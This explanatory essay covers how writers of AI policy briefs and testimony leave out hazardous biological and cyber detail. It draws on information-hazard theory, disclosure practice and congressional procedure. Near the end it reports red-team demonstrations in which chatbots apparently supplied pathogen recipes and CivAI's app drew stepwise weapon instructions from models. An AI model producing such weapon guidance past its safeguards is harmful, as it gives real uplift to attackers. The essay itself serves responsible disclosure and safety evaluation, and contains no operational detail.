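# Keeping Hazardous Operational Detail Out of AI Policy Briefs and Testimony

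## What the norm asks and where it comes from

People who warn governments about dangerous AI capabilities mostly follow an unwritten rule that they should describe the danger but leave out the instructions. The rule covers policy briefs, testimony before legislatures and the published tests that both draw on. It matters most for biological weapons and attacks on computer networks, where a page of accurate text can spare an attacker some of the work.

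A legislator may have to decide whether AI developers must test their models for help with biological weapons before releasing them. To decide, the legislator needs to know whether the danger is real, how large it is and what would reduce it, but seldom how to bring it about. Knowing how many people took part in a test and what they could already do with a search engine might change the legislator's vote, but knowing which laboratory step the model got right almost certainly would not. Leaving that step out is difficult because it is often the most convincing evidence the writer has.

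### The vocabulary

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the norm its central term in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread. The definition is broad enough to include spoiling the end of a film, so policy writing also needs narrower terms.

Under this norm, writers should leave out operational detail, which is information that would help someone choose, prepare or carry out an attack. Examples include a protocol, a supplier's name or a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that someone gains from a source, compared with what they could already do. A chatbot that recites an encyclopedia entry on a pathogen gives almost no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

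Bostrom sorted information hazards into six types by how the information travels, then sorted them again by the kind of harm that follows. A *data hazard* lies in specifics, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or a bomb's blueprint. An *idea hazard* needs no specifics, because a capable developer who hears that something is possible can work out the rest. An *attention hazard* arises from pointing people to something already public but little noticed. A template hazard arises when people copy a bad model, a signalling hazard when the act of speaking reveals something about the speaker, and an evocation hazard when a vivid description sets off a state of mind that dry prose would not. Of the many harms he lists, the one that concerns policy writers is the enemy hazard, in which an adversary becomes stronger by obtaining information.

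Most writers would spot a data hazard in their own draft, but attention hazards are easier to miss because "it's all on the internet anyway" feels like a complete answer. Bostrom replied that an adversary must search among countless ways of doing harm, so a well-informed pointer to the potent ones saves effort. A footnote citing an obscure paper could be enough to point the way. Concealment is also risky, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is worth having. Bostrom did not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of openness. Policy writers have mostly borrowed their approach to that question from people who work on biology.

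### The biosecurity argument

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argued that biosecurity practice still focused on physical materials although the greater worry had shifted to information. They also thought "openness versus secrecy" was the wrong way to frame the debate. Much biological knowledge is dual use, meaning that the same result can help both a vaccine developer and a weapon maker, and no clear line separates safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge.

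How hazardous a fact is also depends on who might use it. If the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, they probably already know an easily discovered fact, or soon will, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. But if they are many and unskilled, most of them might never have found the same fact on their own. Much of the concern about chatbots and weapons is about unskilled people, and in those cases this reasoning favours withholding the fact.

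Lewis and colleagues made three recommendations:

- **Anticipate the hazard before the work begins.** A late attempt at secrecy can backfire, because a public quarrel over whether to release a result also advertises it. They offered some rules of thumb for spotting trouble early. Information is more hazardous the more it adds to what is already widely available, and the hardest piece of a puzzle is the worst one to give away, whether it is an experimental result or practical know-how. Doubt about the size of a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it costs more than overestimating it.
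- **Compare how much the information helps good and bad actors.** This means picturing the worst plausible scenario and asking how large a piece of it the information supplies.
- **Disclose in the way that most disadvantages bad actors.** The options between full publication and silence include checking who gets access, and declining to spell out a misuse that an expert reader could infer.

The last recommendation does not always mean saying less. In 2013 researchers identified what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without depositing the genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed, on the ground that nobody had yet developed an antitoxin against it. This looked responsible. It also severely cut the number of research groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received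 strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. The first papers had overstated the danger, and the decision to withhold had made that harder to discover. (The suspicion that secrecy hides weak evidence follows AI warnings as well.)

Lewis and colleagues judged that the balance in this case may have favoured at least limited disclosure, since the worst outcome was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe. They set a higher bar for disclosing a 2001 mousepox study with possible implications for smallpox.

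### When a general warning does the damage

A warning can cause harm even if it leaves out operational detail. The usual example is a 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, which needs some care because accounts of it differ.

*Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna (Combating Terrorism Center, 2009), reproduces more of al-Zawahiri's message than most sources do. The message, dated 15 April 1999, was addressed to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. It surfaced after Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Kabul. Al-Zawahiri wrote of the weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", which he said the enemy had done by repeatedly voicing concern about how simple they were to make.

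Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, gives the same date and wording, and takes "them" to mean biological weapons. On the website 911plus, which reposts the passage from a book by Peter Bergen, the message is called a letter and "them" includes chemical weapons too. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, write that al-Qaeda also *began pursuing* biological weapons because of what the enemy said, but the quoted words refer only to becoming aware of them.

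Leitenberg thinks that "severely overheated discussion" in the United States specifically provoked the programme, although the effort failed. The timing offers some support for this view, since Pita and Gunaratna say the programme began in May 1999, a few weeks after the message. They suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of a November 1997 television appearance in which the US defence secretary, William Cohen, used a bag of sugar to illustrate what a small amount of a biological agent could do to a city.

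But George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Bin Laden declared in 1998, before al-Zawahiri wrote, that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. Harmouch (2025) likewise describes an effort that al-Zawahiri ran with religious sanction from the top, which sounds more like settled ambition than a reaction to American television. Leitenberg himself dates the group's attempts from 1997.

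The safer reading is that Western alarm helped steer an organisation that already wanted terrible weapons towards one kind of them. That is still a serious attention hazard. Al-Zawahiri took from the enemy's worries the claim that such weapons were easy to make, without any protocol for making them. A brief that omits every technical detail but includes the claim that anyone with a chatbot could do this still creates the same hazard. Lewis and colleagues cite an older case in which Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, and Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons useful and developed its own.

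### The twenty-fifth person

Restraint also fails unless everyone practises it. Bakerlee and Alexanian warn that even if twenty-four people each think of a dangerous idea and keep quiet, a twenty-fifth can still make it public, which can't be undone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name and a simple model. Suppose that *N* people could each publish something. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts on a private estimate of whether publication would do good. The estimates err at random in both directions. One positive estimate is enough for the item to come out, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the further that person's estimate is likely to sit above the truth. If *p* is the chance that any one person mistakes a harmful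 publication for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In the worked example, the true value of publishing is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which makes *p*, the chance that any one person wrongly judges publishing worthwhile, about 16 percent. Even though nobody in the model is selfish or careless, the chance of release is about 50 percent with four people and nearly 99 percent with twenty-five.

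Their remedy, the principle of conformity, asks people in this position to become less willing to act alone, for example by talking to the others, deferring to an existing institution, or asking how a majority of those who hold the same information would vote. Bakerlee and Alexanian similarly advise checking with more senior people in the field before publishing even a blog post. However, consulting colleagues about a secret can mean revealing it to them.

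Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not obviously favour their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among people with his security clearance. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises that concession. The curse can also work in reverse when any one person can block a decision, because the most pessimistic person then decides. An organisation that gives every reviewer of a brief a veto should expect to suppress too much.

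### What ten years of silence is worth

Bakerlee and Alexanian try to quantify the effect of early release with an example they call "contrived but illustrative". They suppose that a new weapon design accounts for 5 percent of all catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If nobody discloses it, others will rediscover it and discuss it widely in exactly ten years, so the world is exposed to the danger for 20 of the 30 years. If someone publishes it today, the world is exposed for all 30 years, which is 50 percent longer.

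If *R* is the original 30-year risk from all sources, the design contributes 0.05*R* over 20 years of exposure. If risk grows in proportion to time, the design contributes 0.05*R* × 30/20 = 0.075*R* over 30 years. The difference is 0.025*R*, or 2.5 percent of the original total.

The guidance instead says that early release could add 2.5 percentage *points* to the total risk of a global biological catastrophe. The two claims agree only if *R* is 100 percent, which works as an index but not as a probability, because a risk of 100 percent can't increase. If the total risk is 10 percent, early release adds 0.25 points, and if it is 1 percent, early release adds 0.025 points. An increase of 0.25 points in the risk of global catastrophe is still serious, but it is a tenth of the figure in the guidance.

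Even the corrected result depends on several assumptions. The 5 percent figure and the date of rediscovery are both stipulated, and the date matters a lot. If others were going to find the design in two years, exposure would rise only from 28 years to 30, and the addition would shrink to about 0.36 percent of *R*. The other assumptions are that nobody can use the design before it becomes common knowledge, that the yearly danger stays constant afterwards, and that attackers who take it up do not simply drop another plan to do so.

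The most disputable assumption is that defenders gain nothing from the extra ten years. If early publication let them cut the design's average yearly risk by more than a third, publishing would lower the total risk. Bakerlee and Alexanian doubt that this happens often in biology, where fixing a specific weakness is usually far harder than patching software, and where the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air and good protective equipment, do not depend on knowing the specific threat. Their comparison with software is a reason not to apply the same calculation to briefs about computer networks, where someone can usually patch a flaw once the right people know of it.

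### A custom without a rulebook

There seems to be no formal rule on how much hazardous detail the writer of an AI policy brief, or a witness with no classified material, should include. The nearest legal rules cover other situations. Classification binds people who handle state secrets. American policy on dual-use research, as Lewis and colleagues describe it, applies to certain kinds of experiment on listed organisms. The Dutch government tried export controls on influenza research, and critics have called such controls a poor fit for biology. Even within the life sciences, Lewis and colleagues found few procedures or tools for handling information hazards. A group of scientific journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for misuse, but Bostrom and colleagues note that the procedures "lacked legal status".

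Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote their text for discussion groups, and the May 2024 version is for newcomers on a course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. They say it "does not constitute an official policy", and its list of examples that seem safe to discuss is also advice. Some institutions have stricter rules for their own staff, such as the review procedure at the research institute RAND. Otherwise, the norm in AI policy is a custom borrowed from biosecurity, and colleagues enforce it, if anyone does.

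Bakerlee and Alexanian agree with the complaint that such caution is awful for clear thinking. They say it hampers coordination and makes it harder for new people to work out what is going on. They were also fairly relaxed about published red-teaming of AI models (testing a system by trying to make it produce harmful results), at least as it stood in March 2024, because it could lead directly to better safeguards and dealt with easier access to known routes rather than the search for new ones.

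The custom existed in policy writing before anyone worried about chatbots. Leitenberg's 2009 essay is mostly an attack on exaggerated warnings, but he also objects to a published technical paper that he thought revealed too much. In an endnote, he says he is withholding the citation to avoid spreading the information further. Readers learn what kind of paper it was and why it troubled him, but they have no citation with which to check his account.

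## Deciding which details to leave out

Leitenberg described a worrying paper but withheld its citation. A policy brief may require dozens of similar choices. They are easier to make one sentence at a time, because a paragraph that looks harmless overall can still contain a hazardous detail, such as a product name.

### Four questions for each sentence

The writer asks these questions in order:

1. What decision does the sentence support? If it would not change what a legislator or regulator does, it can go, and nobody has to work out how dangerous it is. Many hazardous sentences fail at this point. Bakerlee and Alexanian would wager that decisions about priorities rarely hinge on the mechanism of a speculative threat.
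2. Whom else does it help? The writer pictures a reader who wants to cause harm and asks what work the sentence would spare that person.
3. How easily could that person find it already? A public fact can still be an attention hazard. "Someone else will publish it soon" is also a weaker excuse than it sounds. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that Darwin arrived at natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did.
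4. Would a more general statement support the same decision?

The writer keeps a sentence if it supports a decision and gives an attacker nothing new. If it would help an attacker but a vaguer version would serve the legislator equally well, the writer generalises it. If an official needs the specific version to act on a particular supplier or product, the writer shares it through a private channel, such as a closed briefing. The writer cuts any sentence that fits none of these cases.

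Footnotes, figures and annexes need the same check, and so does the draft as a whole. If one sentence gives a supplier's country and another gives its size, a reader may be able to identify the company by combining them.

### What may be said and what may not

Bakerlee and Alexanian's list of topics that seem safe to discuss is useful mainly because several entries also identify related details that are unsafe. For example, laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, some of which screen orders for dangerous sequences and suspicious customers. It is fine to say that not all suppliers screen adequately, but a list of the ones that fail would be an information hazard. A legislator deciding whether to make screening compulsory needs to know only that some suppliers screen inadequately, and an inspector who needs the list can get it privately.

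A writer may likewise describe a hypothetical virus by its effects. Bakerlee and Alexanian give the example of "SARS-CoV-X", which kills 99 percent of the people it infects, spreads like measles and resists every current vaccine. This description is enough to plan stocks of protective equipment. Speculating about the biology behind such a virus would add nothing to the plan and might help someone who wanted to make one.

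The entry on AI is harder to apply. It allows discussion of how well chatbots explain well-known weapons agents and how researchers measure this, but it lists information about a chatbot's ability to invent new weapons as potentially hazardous. The entry dates from May 2024, when models were much weaker. Naming the most helpful model now also shows an attacker which one to use, so a brief that argues for a rule covering every developer may do better with "a leading model".

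### The DNA supplier test

In July 2024, MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt gave the Senate a good example of a specific warning that leaves out most of the hazardous detail. He testified in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (Esvelt, 2024) that his team, with the FBI's approval, had ordered fragments of 1918 influenza DNA from 38 suppliers. The customer had no ties to influenza research, but 36 of the suppliers shipped the fragments, and nobody broke the law.

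The testimony names no supplier. It does name the virus, but federal researchers had published the genome in 2005, and the 1918 pandemic is well known. Esvelt also said that the virus may or may not cause a pandemic today, a caveat that a careless advocate would have left out.

Publishing the count carries some risk. When 36 of 38 suppliers ship, withholding their names protects less than it would if only two had shipped. But policymakers need the count to decide how to respond. A regulator could have spoken to two suppliers directly, whereas 36 failures suggest that a law is missing. Esvelt's article for general readers, *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, opens with the same finding without the count, which may be enough for people who are not drafting the law.

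One remark in the testimony does worse on the four questions. Esvelt told the senators how little training part of the work now takes. The remark supports a decision, because the number of people who could carry out an attack affects how urgently Congress should act. But it also resembles the claim about ease that al-Zawahiri took from his enemies. Esvelt could have made most of the argument by saying, "The number of people able to do this is growing."

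The later peer-reviewed account, *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026), reports that the team notified the suppliers privately and waited more than 90 days before going public. Only one of the 36 suppliers had asked for proof of authorisation from a third party. Several explained that they could not insist on it without losing customers to less careful rivals, which is a strong reason to doubt that a voluntary scheme will work. The team also placed new orders with eight American suppliers several weeks after law enforcement was expected to have spoken to them, and all eight shipped the orders.

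When several accounts of a test exist, a brief should cite the one that supports the claim with the least operational detail, which in this case is the testimony.

### History in place of speculation

Bakerlee and Alexanian also advise grounding discussion of biological threats in well-known historical cases. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies did this at a Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2023 (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023).

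Allen wanted to show that making biological weapons once required a large organisation but may no longer. He began with the American programme of the Second World War, which employed roughly 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists, and cost $40 million over several years. The programme was about a twentieth the size of the Manhattan Project, and officials at the time thought it was the smallest that could work. His second example was Aum Shinrikyo, which tried several times in the 1990s to make and use biological weapons. It failed, but it completed many of the steps with only a handful of trained scientists. A senator can understand the trend from these two cases without learning anything about how to make a weapon.

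Allen's two historical cases don't cover the present, so he also named a modern technique and the kind of pathogen that a group like Aum might try to make with it. He could have made the same point by saying only that newer tools have cut the cost and skill required.

The other two witnesses disagreed about AI without going into technical detail. Jeff Alstott of RAND said that AI systems could already help non-state actors with biological attacks. Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University replied that the information barrier was already extremely low, so measures such as DNA screening probably deserved higher priority. When a senator pressed him on the size of the risk, Alstott described the design of an ongoing experiment comparing teams with and without AI, but declined to give interim results.

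### Why software is different

The 90-day wait in the DNA test came from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a cybersecurity practice. Someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, sets a deadline, and publishes the details once a fix is out or the deadline has passed. The practice is settled enough to have official guidance. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that in July American, Japanese, Dutch and British cybersecurity bodies jointly advised software makers on how to run such a programme.

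Publishing a software flaw is tolerable because a fix usually exists by then, and the threat of publication encourages the vendor to work quickly. A biological weakness usually has no vendor or patch. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* records that a federal advisory board was examining in 2006 whether American rules adequately covered the synthesis of dangerous pathogens. In April 2026, the legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* found that the main federal programme covered only whole genomes, which excludes the kind of order Esvelt's team placed. A writer who publishes a biological weakness on a software timetable may do so decades before anyone fixes it.

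AI is now shortening the timetable for disclosing software flaws. Since 2021 Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws, has given vendors 90 days to produce a fix, then waited another 30 for users to install it before publishing the details. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days no longer hide much and may create "a false sense of secrecy". Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that the team will move to a 60-day window in February 2027 and a 30-day window in January 2028.

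The AI developer Anthropic is making a similar change. In May 2026, its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, was generally to withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch so that users had time to install it. In November, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would shorten its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the new deadlines start in 2027 and attributes the change to the growing chance that somebody else will find the same flaw.

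A recent case shows how real that chance is. *Patch the Planet* (2026), by ChatGPT developer OpenAI, describes critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. A security firm found one of them with an OpenAI model, and a second firm, Wiz, independently found and reported the same flaws. A coalition spent two months preparing fixes and protections before anyone disclosed the flaws. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that OpenAI has since drawn a five-stage plan from the episode, under which the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

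For someone writing a brief, this mostly affects the third question. Once a patch is out, a capable attacker can probably find the flaw anyway, and the writer can cite the vendor's public notice. Before that, the detail should go only to the vendor and the people coordinating the fix. A working exploit usually fails the first question in either case, because no legislator's vote depends on it. Some flaws take exceptionally long to repair, and Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its deadlines for them. A writer should treat these flaws more like biological weaknesses.

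### Scoring a whole project

The four questions apply once a draft exists, but RAND's biosecurity centre wants its researchers to start earlier, before a project has funding. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out two forms for doing this.

The first form has 10 questions, usually takes less than half an hour and accompanies the project proposal. Its questions cover what hazardous information the work might produce, who could exploit it, how much harm that could do, and what benefits the world would lose if the researchers held it back. Researchers who expect no hazard can say so at the first question and skip the follow-ups. The second form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. It is due within eight weeks of the start and no later than the project's midpoint, when the team has a better idea of what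 it is finding. The team completes both forms again at the end, before publication, to catch anything unexpected.

Four questions on the second form yield a likelihood score from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"), and another four yield a consequence score from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The team averages each set, converts the averages to what RAND calls anchored scores, and looks up the pair in a five-by-five matrix. The matrix gives one of four risk groups:

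| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed, with no restriction |
| Intermediate | Proceed, and publish without the hazardous information |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

The study in the worked example scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence, which puts it in the intermediate group. The team therefore continues the study and publishes its results without the methodology or the sensitive datasets. For a test of an AI model, "methodology" is best read narrowly. The laboratory procedure that the volunteers were asked about should be left out, but the number of volunteers can be published because hiding it would protect nobody.

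On the high-risk group, one of RAND's experts cautioned that information becomes very hard to control after it reaches a government, even if it is shared on a need-to-know basis.

Atanda and colleagues admit that the matrix handles small probabilities badly. Its lowest likelihood score covers everything from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely", so a probability of 0.01 percent and one of 1 percent can both score 1. Suppose that the misuse in question would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is

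0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100

in the first case and

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

in the second. The matrix treats the two projects alike although one is a hundred times worse in expectation. Atanda and colleagues advise extra judgement for unlikely but grave events, including direct calculations of this sort. Unfortunately many warnings about AI and pandemics concern exactly such events, so the matrix is least reliable where a policy writer would most like to use it.

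### Who decides, and what they write down

At RAND, researchers propose scores and the organisation's leadership decides. Leadership can convene a panel of experts for a difficult case, but the panel only advises. This process is quick and keeps sensitive material among few people, but it also lets an organisation judge whether its own secrecy is justified.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, worries that an exception for hazardous information could become a cover for selective openness. The July 2026 paper proposes that a review committee approve every restriction. It would have at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. Before withholding anything, the committee would sign a record that covers:

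- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible that is, and how much harm to expect
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger
- how much to release, on a four-level scale from fully public to delayed
- a date or condition for looking at the decision again.

The committee should not approve the restriction if any item is missing, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to withhold the material. A public log then shows which categories of material the committee withheld, at what level, until when, and who signed. Anyone may challenge the entry, and the challenge goes to a new committee. At least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision.

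The log can itself become the kind of clumsy concealment Bostrom warned about. Broad categories such as "laboratory procedure" help, because a journalist or a rival researcher can see what kind of thing is missing without an attacker learning where to look.

The procedure may also be too demanding for a short brief. Navaie puts claims that justify governance decisions in the strictest tier, which requires a standing body with recorded minutes, and few advocacy groups have such a body. As a compromise, a committee could review the underlying test once, and everyone who later writes about it could follow the committee's record. For details that no committee has seen, a small office could ask one colleague and one outside specialist, and keep a private note of what kind of detail it removed, why, who agreed and when to reconsider the decision.

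### An invented draft, sorted

Suppose that a brief contains the two paragraphs below. The studies and figures are fictional, and square brackets mark where a real draft would have something hazardous. The biological paragraph has six sentences:

| Draft sentence | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Congress should require developers to test new models for help with biological weapons. | Keep | This is the decision itself. |
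| In a trial, 40 volunteers with a chatbot scored higher on a planning exercise than 40 with only a search engine. | Keep | It is study design and a result, and it helps no attacker. |
| The chatbot helped most with [laboratory step], where it suggested [correction]. | Generalise | Congress needs only the kind of help. The developer can have the rest privately. |
| Volunteers noticed that [supplier] did not check its customers. | Move to a private channel | An agency could act on the name. The public needs to know only that some suppliers screen poorly. |
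| An overlooked paper, [citation], describes an easier method. | Cut | It is an attention hazard and no decision depends on it. |
| Anyone with a laptop can now build a weapon. | Cut | The trial did not show this, and the claim advertises ease. |

The cyber paragraph has five:

| Draft sentence | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Congress should fund faster software updates in hospitals. | Keep | This is the decision itself. |
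| In a simulation, an AI agent broke into seven of ten hospital networks. | Keep | It gives the scale of the problem and no method. |
| It entered through a flaw in [product A], which the vendor fixed in March and has described in a public notice. | Keep, with the name | Hospitals can check whether they have the update, and silence would hide little from an attacker. |
| It then used a flaw in [product B], which has no fix yet. | Move to a private channel | The vendor needs the report now. The public can wait for the patch or the deadline. |
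| The annex prints the agent's commands. | Cut, annex included | No vote depends on the commands, even those for the flaw that has a fix. |

After sorting, the paragraphs read:

> Congress should require developers to test new models for help with biological weapons. In a trial, 40 volunteers with a chatbot scored higher on a planning exercise than 40 with only a search engine. The chatbot helped most with practical problems. Some DNA suppliers also screen their customers poorly.

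> Congress should fund faster software updates in hospitals. In a simulation, an AI agent broke into seven of ten hospital networks. It entered through a flaw in [product A], which the vendor fixed in March and has described in a public notice.

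## Choosing between public text, private briefing and demonstration

In the invented draft, the name of a careless DNA supplier and an unpatched flaw both went to a private channel. Somebody has to arrange that channel, and it may be less private than it sounds.

### From the published brief to the closed room

A think tank usually reaches legislators through a published brief. If the brief attracts attention, a committee may invite its author to testify, and private meetings may follow. The American rules below come from two Congressional Research Service reports, *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) for the House and *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) for the Senate.

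| Channel | Who sees it | Permanent record | Suitable detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published brief | Anyone | Yes, including copies the author can't recall | The finding, the study design and the decision they support |
| Written statement | Anyone, often before the hearing | Yes | The same as the brief |
| Oral testimony | Anyone | Yes, as a transcript or recording | A summary of the written statement |
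| Questions from members | Anyone | Yes, with the testimony | Nothing more specific than the written statement |
| Written follow-up | The committee, then usually anyone | Usually, in the published hearing | The same as the written statement |
| Closed briefing | Invited members, staff or officials | Often no official one, but people take notes | A supplier's or product's name, if someone present can act on it |
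| Live demonstration | Whoever is in the room | Often no official one, but people talk | What the model will do, with the hazardous output hidden |

House committees normally post a witness's statement at least 24 hours before the hearing, and no later than the day after it. They may redact the statement first, but only to protect the witness's privacy and security. Nobody on the committee is responsible for catching hazardous details, so the witness must remove them before submitting the statement. Some committees keep statements with classified or sensitive content in their own rooms, and a witness who wants this should ask before submitting anything.

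The Senate must put a transcript or recording of a public hearing online within 21 business days. Its committees usually publish the full hearing as well, sometimes with charts, research materials and the witness's written answers to later questions. A background paper that a witness gives to a staff member could therefore be published. The written answers probably need the most care, because they feel like private correspondence with one senator and the witness has unlimited space to add detail.

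### Closing a hearing

A House committee can close a hearing only by a recorded vote, taken in public with a majority of its members present. The members must decide that disclosure would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law enforcement information, or break a law or a House rule. Being hazardous is not itself a ground for closure, so a witness with unclassified laboratory details would have to persuade them that publication endangers national security. As few as two members can vote, though, to close the hearing briefly while they discuss whether it does.

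Senate committees may similarly discuss in private whether one of the permitted reasons for closing a meeting applies, then vote in public on whether to close it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Rule I—Meetings of the Committee* allows closed meetings on one subject for up to 14 days.

Testimony given in a closed hearing can still reach people outside the committee, and the witness has no control over this. House members from other committees can normally attend, and the committee can later vote to release the evidence. The Homeland Security Committee also lets its members and staff pass closed testimony to officials who decide whether to classify it.

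A briefing is easier to arrange. Under the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Rules* for 2017–18, which cover briefings separately from hearings, the chair should give members notice of a briefing, normally three days. A meeting in one legislator's office needs only an appointment.

In Britain, select committees publish written evidence by default, according to the House of Commons' *Guide for witnesses giving written or oral evidence*, but an outside witness can ask for privacy. UK Parliament's *Give evidence to a select committee* describes two options. An anonymous submission is published without the author's name, while a confidential one is read privately by members and not published. Because an anonymous submission would still make any hazardous text public, a writer with operational detail needs confidentiality and should agree it with the committee's clerk before sending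 the text.

The committee makes the final decision about what to publish. Hansard (1949), the official record of debates, describes a procedure in which the witness says which parts should stay unpublished for security reasons and the committee decides. Freedom-of-information law also applies to Parliament. According to UK Parliament's *Freedom of Information Act practice note for committee clerks*, most of the exemptions involve a public interest test, and a requester who is refused information can appeal.

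### When a member asks for the missing detail

Sooner or later a legislator will ask, on camera, "What exactly did it tell them?" A witness who refuses abruptly looks evasive, and one who hints darkly creates an attention hazard. It is better to state the finding, say what kind of detail is missing and why, and offer a private route. For the invented chatbot trial, the answer might be:

> Volunteers with the chatbot made better plans than volunteers with a search engine. I'm leaving out which laboratory problems the chatbot helped with, because that could save work for someone attempting this for real. The developer has those results, and I've asked your staff to arrange a private briefing on what they mean for this bill.

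The last sentence has to be true, so before the hearing the witness should find out who could receive the detail and whether that person could act on it. A senator may need only a fuller explanation of the risk, while the details of the laboratory problem should go to the developer.

Committee staff often draft the members' questions, so a witness can tell staff before the hearing which details he or she won't give in public. Members can still ask what they like. In the House, every committee member may question each witness for five minutes, and a committee can allow some members up to an hour, so a witness may hear the same question several times in different words.

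Narrow questions about withheld detail are the most dangerous. If a member asks whether the problem was in one stage of the work or another, a truthful "no" removes one possibility, and a few such answers may identify the detail. The witness should decline to confirm or deny any guess, including wrong ones, and repeat the original explanation. "I don't know" is fine when it is true, but using it to avoid a question would damage the witness's credibility if the full results came out.

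### Test tubes at the White House

Some advocates think a description will never persuade officials, who need to see the danger for themselves. In spring 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small black box to a briefing at the White House. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

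Casagrande had been testing models for Anthropic, which let him brief the government on his findings. Esvelt, who later ran the test of DNA suppliers, had bought the synthetic DNA. The officials saw real materials, but these were not infectious without skilled laboratory work.

Accounts differ on which chatbot was used. Bloomberg names Anthropic's Claude, but Dance's *New York Times* article, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, says Esvelt used ChatGPT. A written report of the test would probably have identified the chatbot.

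That December Casagrande gave a public account of his work to a forum run by Senator Chuck Schumer. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, calls it "a high-level summary of what can be shared publicly". It doesn't mention the box or name a pathogen, but it says that his team asked the models several dozen questions at least ten times each, and that the models answered almost all of them accurately at least some of the time. This is much less memorable than a box of test tubes, but it gives a sceptic more to examine.

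Chemjobber (2024), in *Biological weapons from AI?*, a chemist's blog post about the Bloomberg article, complains that "it's easy to fool non-scientists" and that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak instead of the box. The comparison goes too far, because DNA made to order for a particular pathogen is much closer to that pathogen than a steak is. But the tubes showed only that someone with expert help could buy the ingredients. A frightened official was likely to infer that a beginner could turn them into a weapon, which the tubes couldn't show.

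### CivAI's private showings

CivAI, a nonprofit founded in 2023, works mainly on demonstrations. In January 2026, TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* reported that the group had given about two dozen private showings in Washington to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees. Its app got popular AI models to produce what looked like detailed instructions for making two dangerous pathogens. Users could click on any step for further explanation.

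CivAI has not released the app, but TIME's article names the pathogens and the two models, which came from Google and Anthropic and were no longer their latest. An organisation that shows its work to a journalist gives up some control over which details reach the public.

CivAI's co-founder Siddharth Hiregowdara described a meeting at which the demonstration shocked senior congressional staff who dealt with national security. Two weeks earlier, a large AI company's lobbyists had told the staff that safeguards prevented this kind of behaviour. The demonstration was a fair reply to a claim about all the company's models, but it didn't refute the lobbyists if they meant only the newest ones, which TIME says resist such attempts better.

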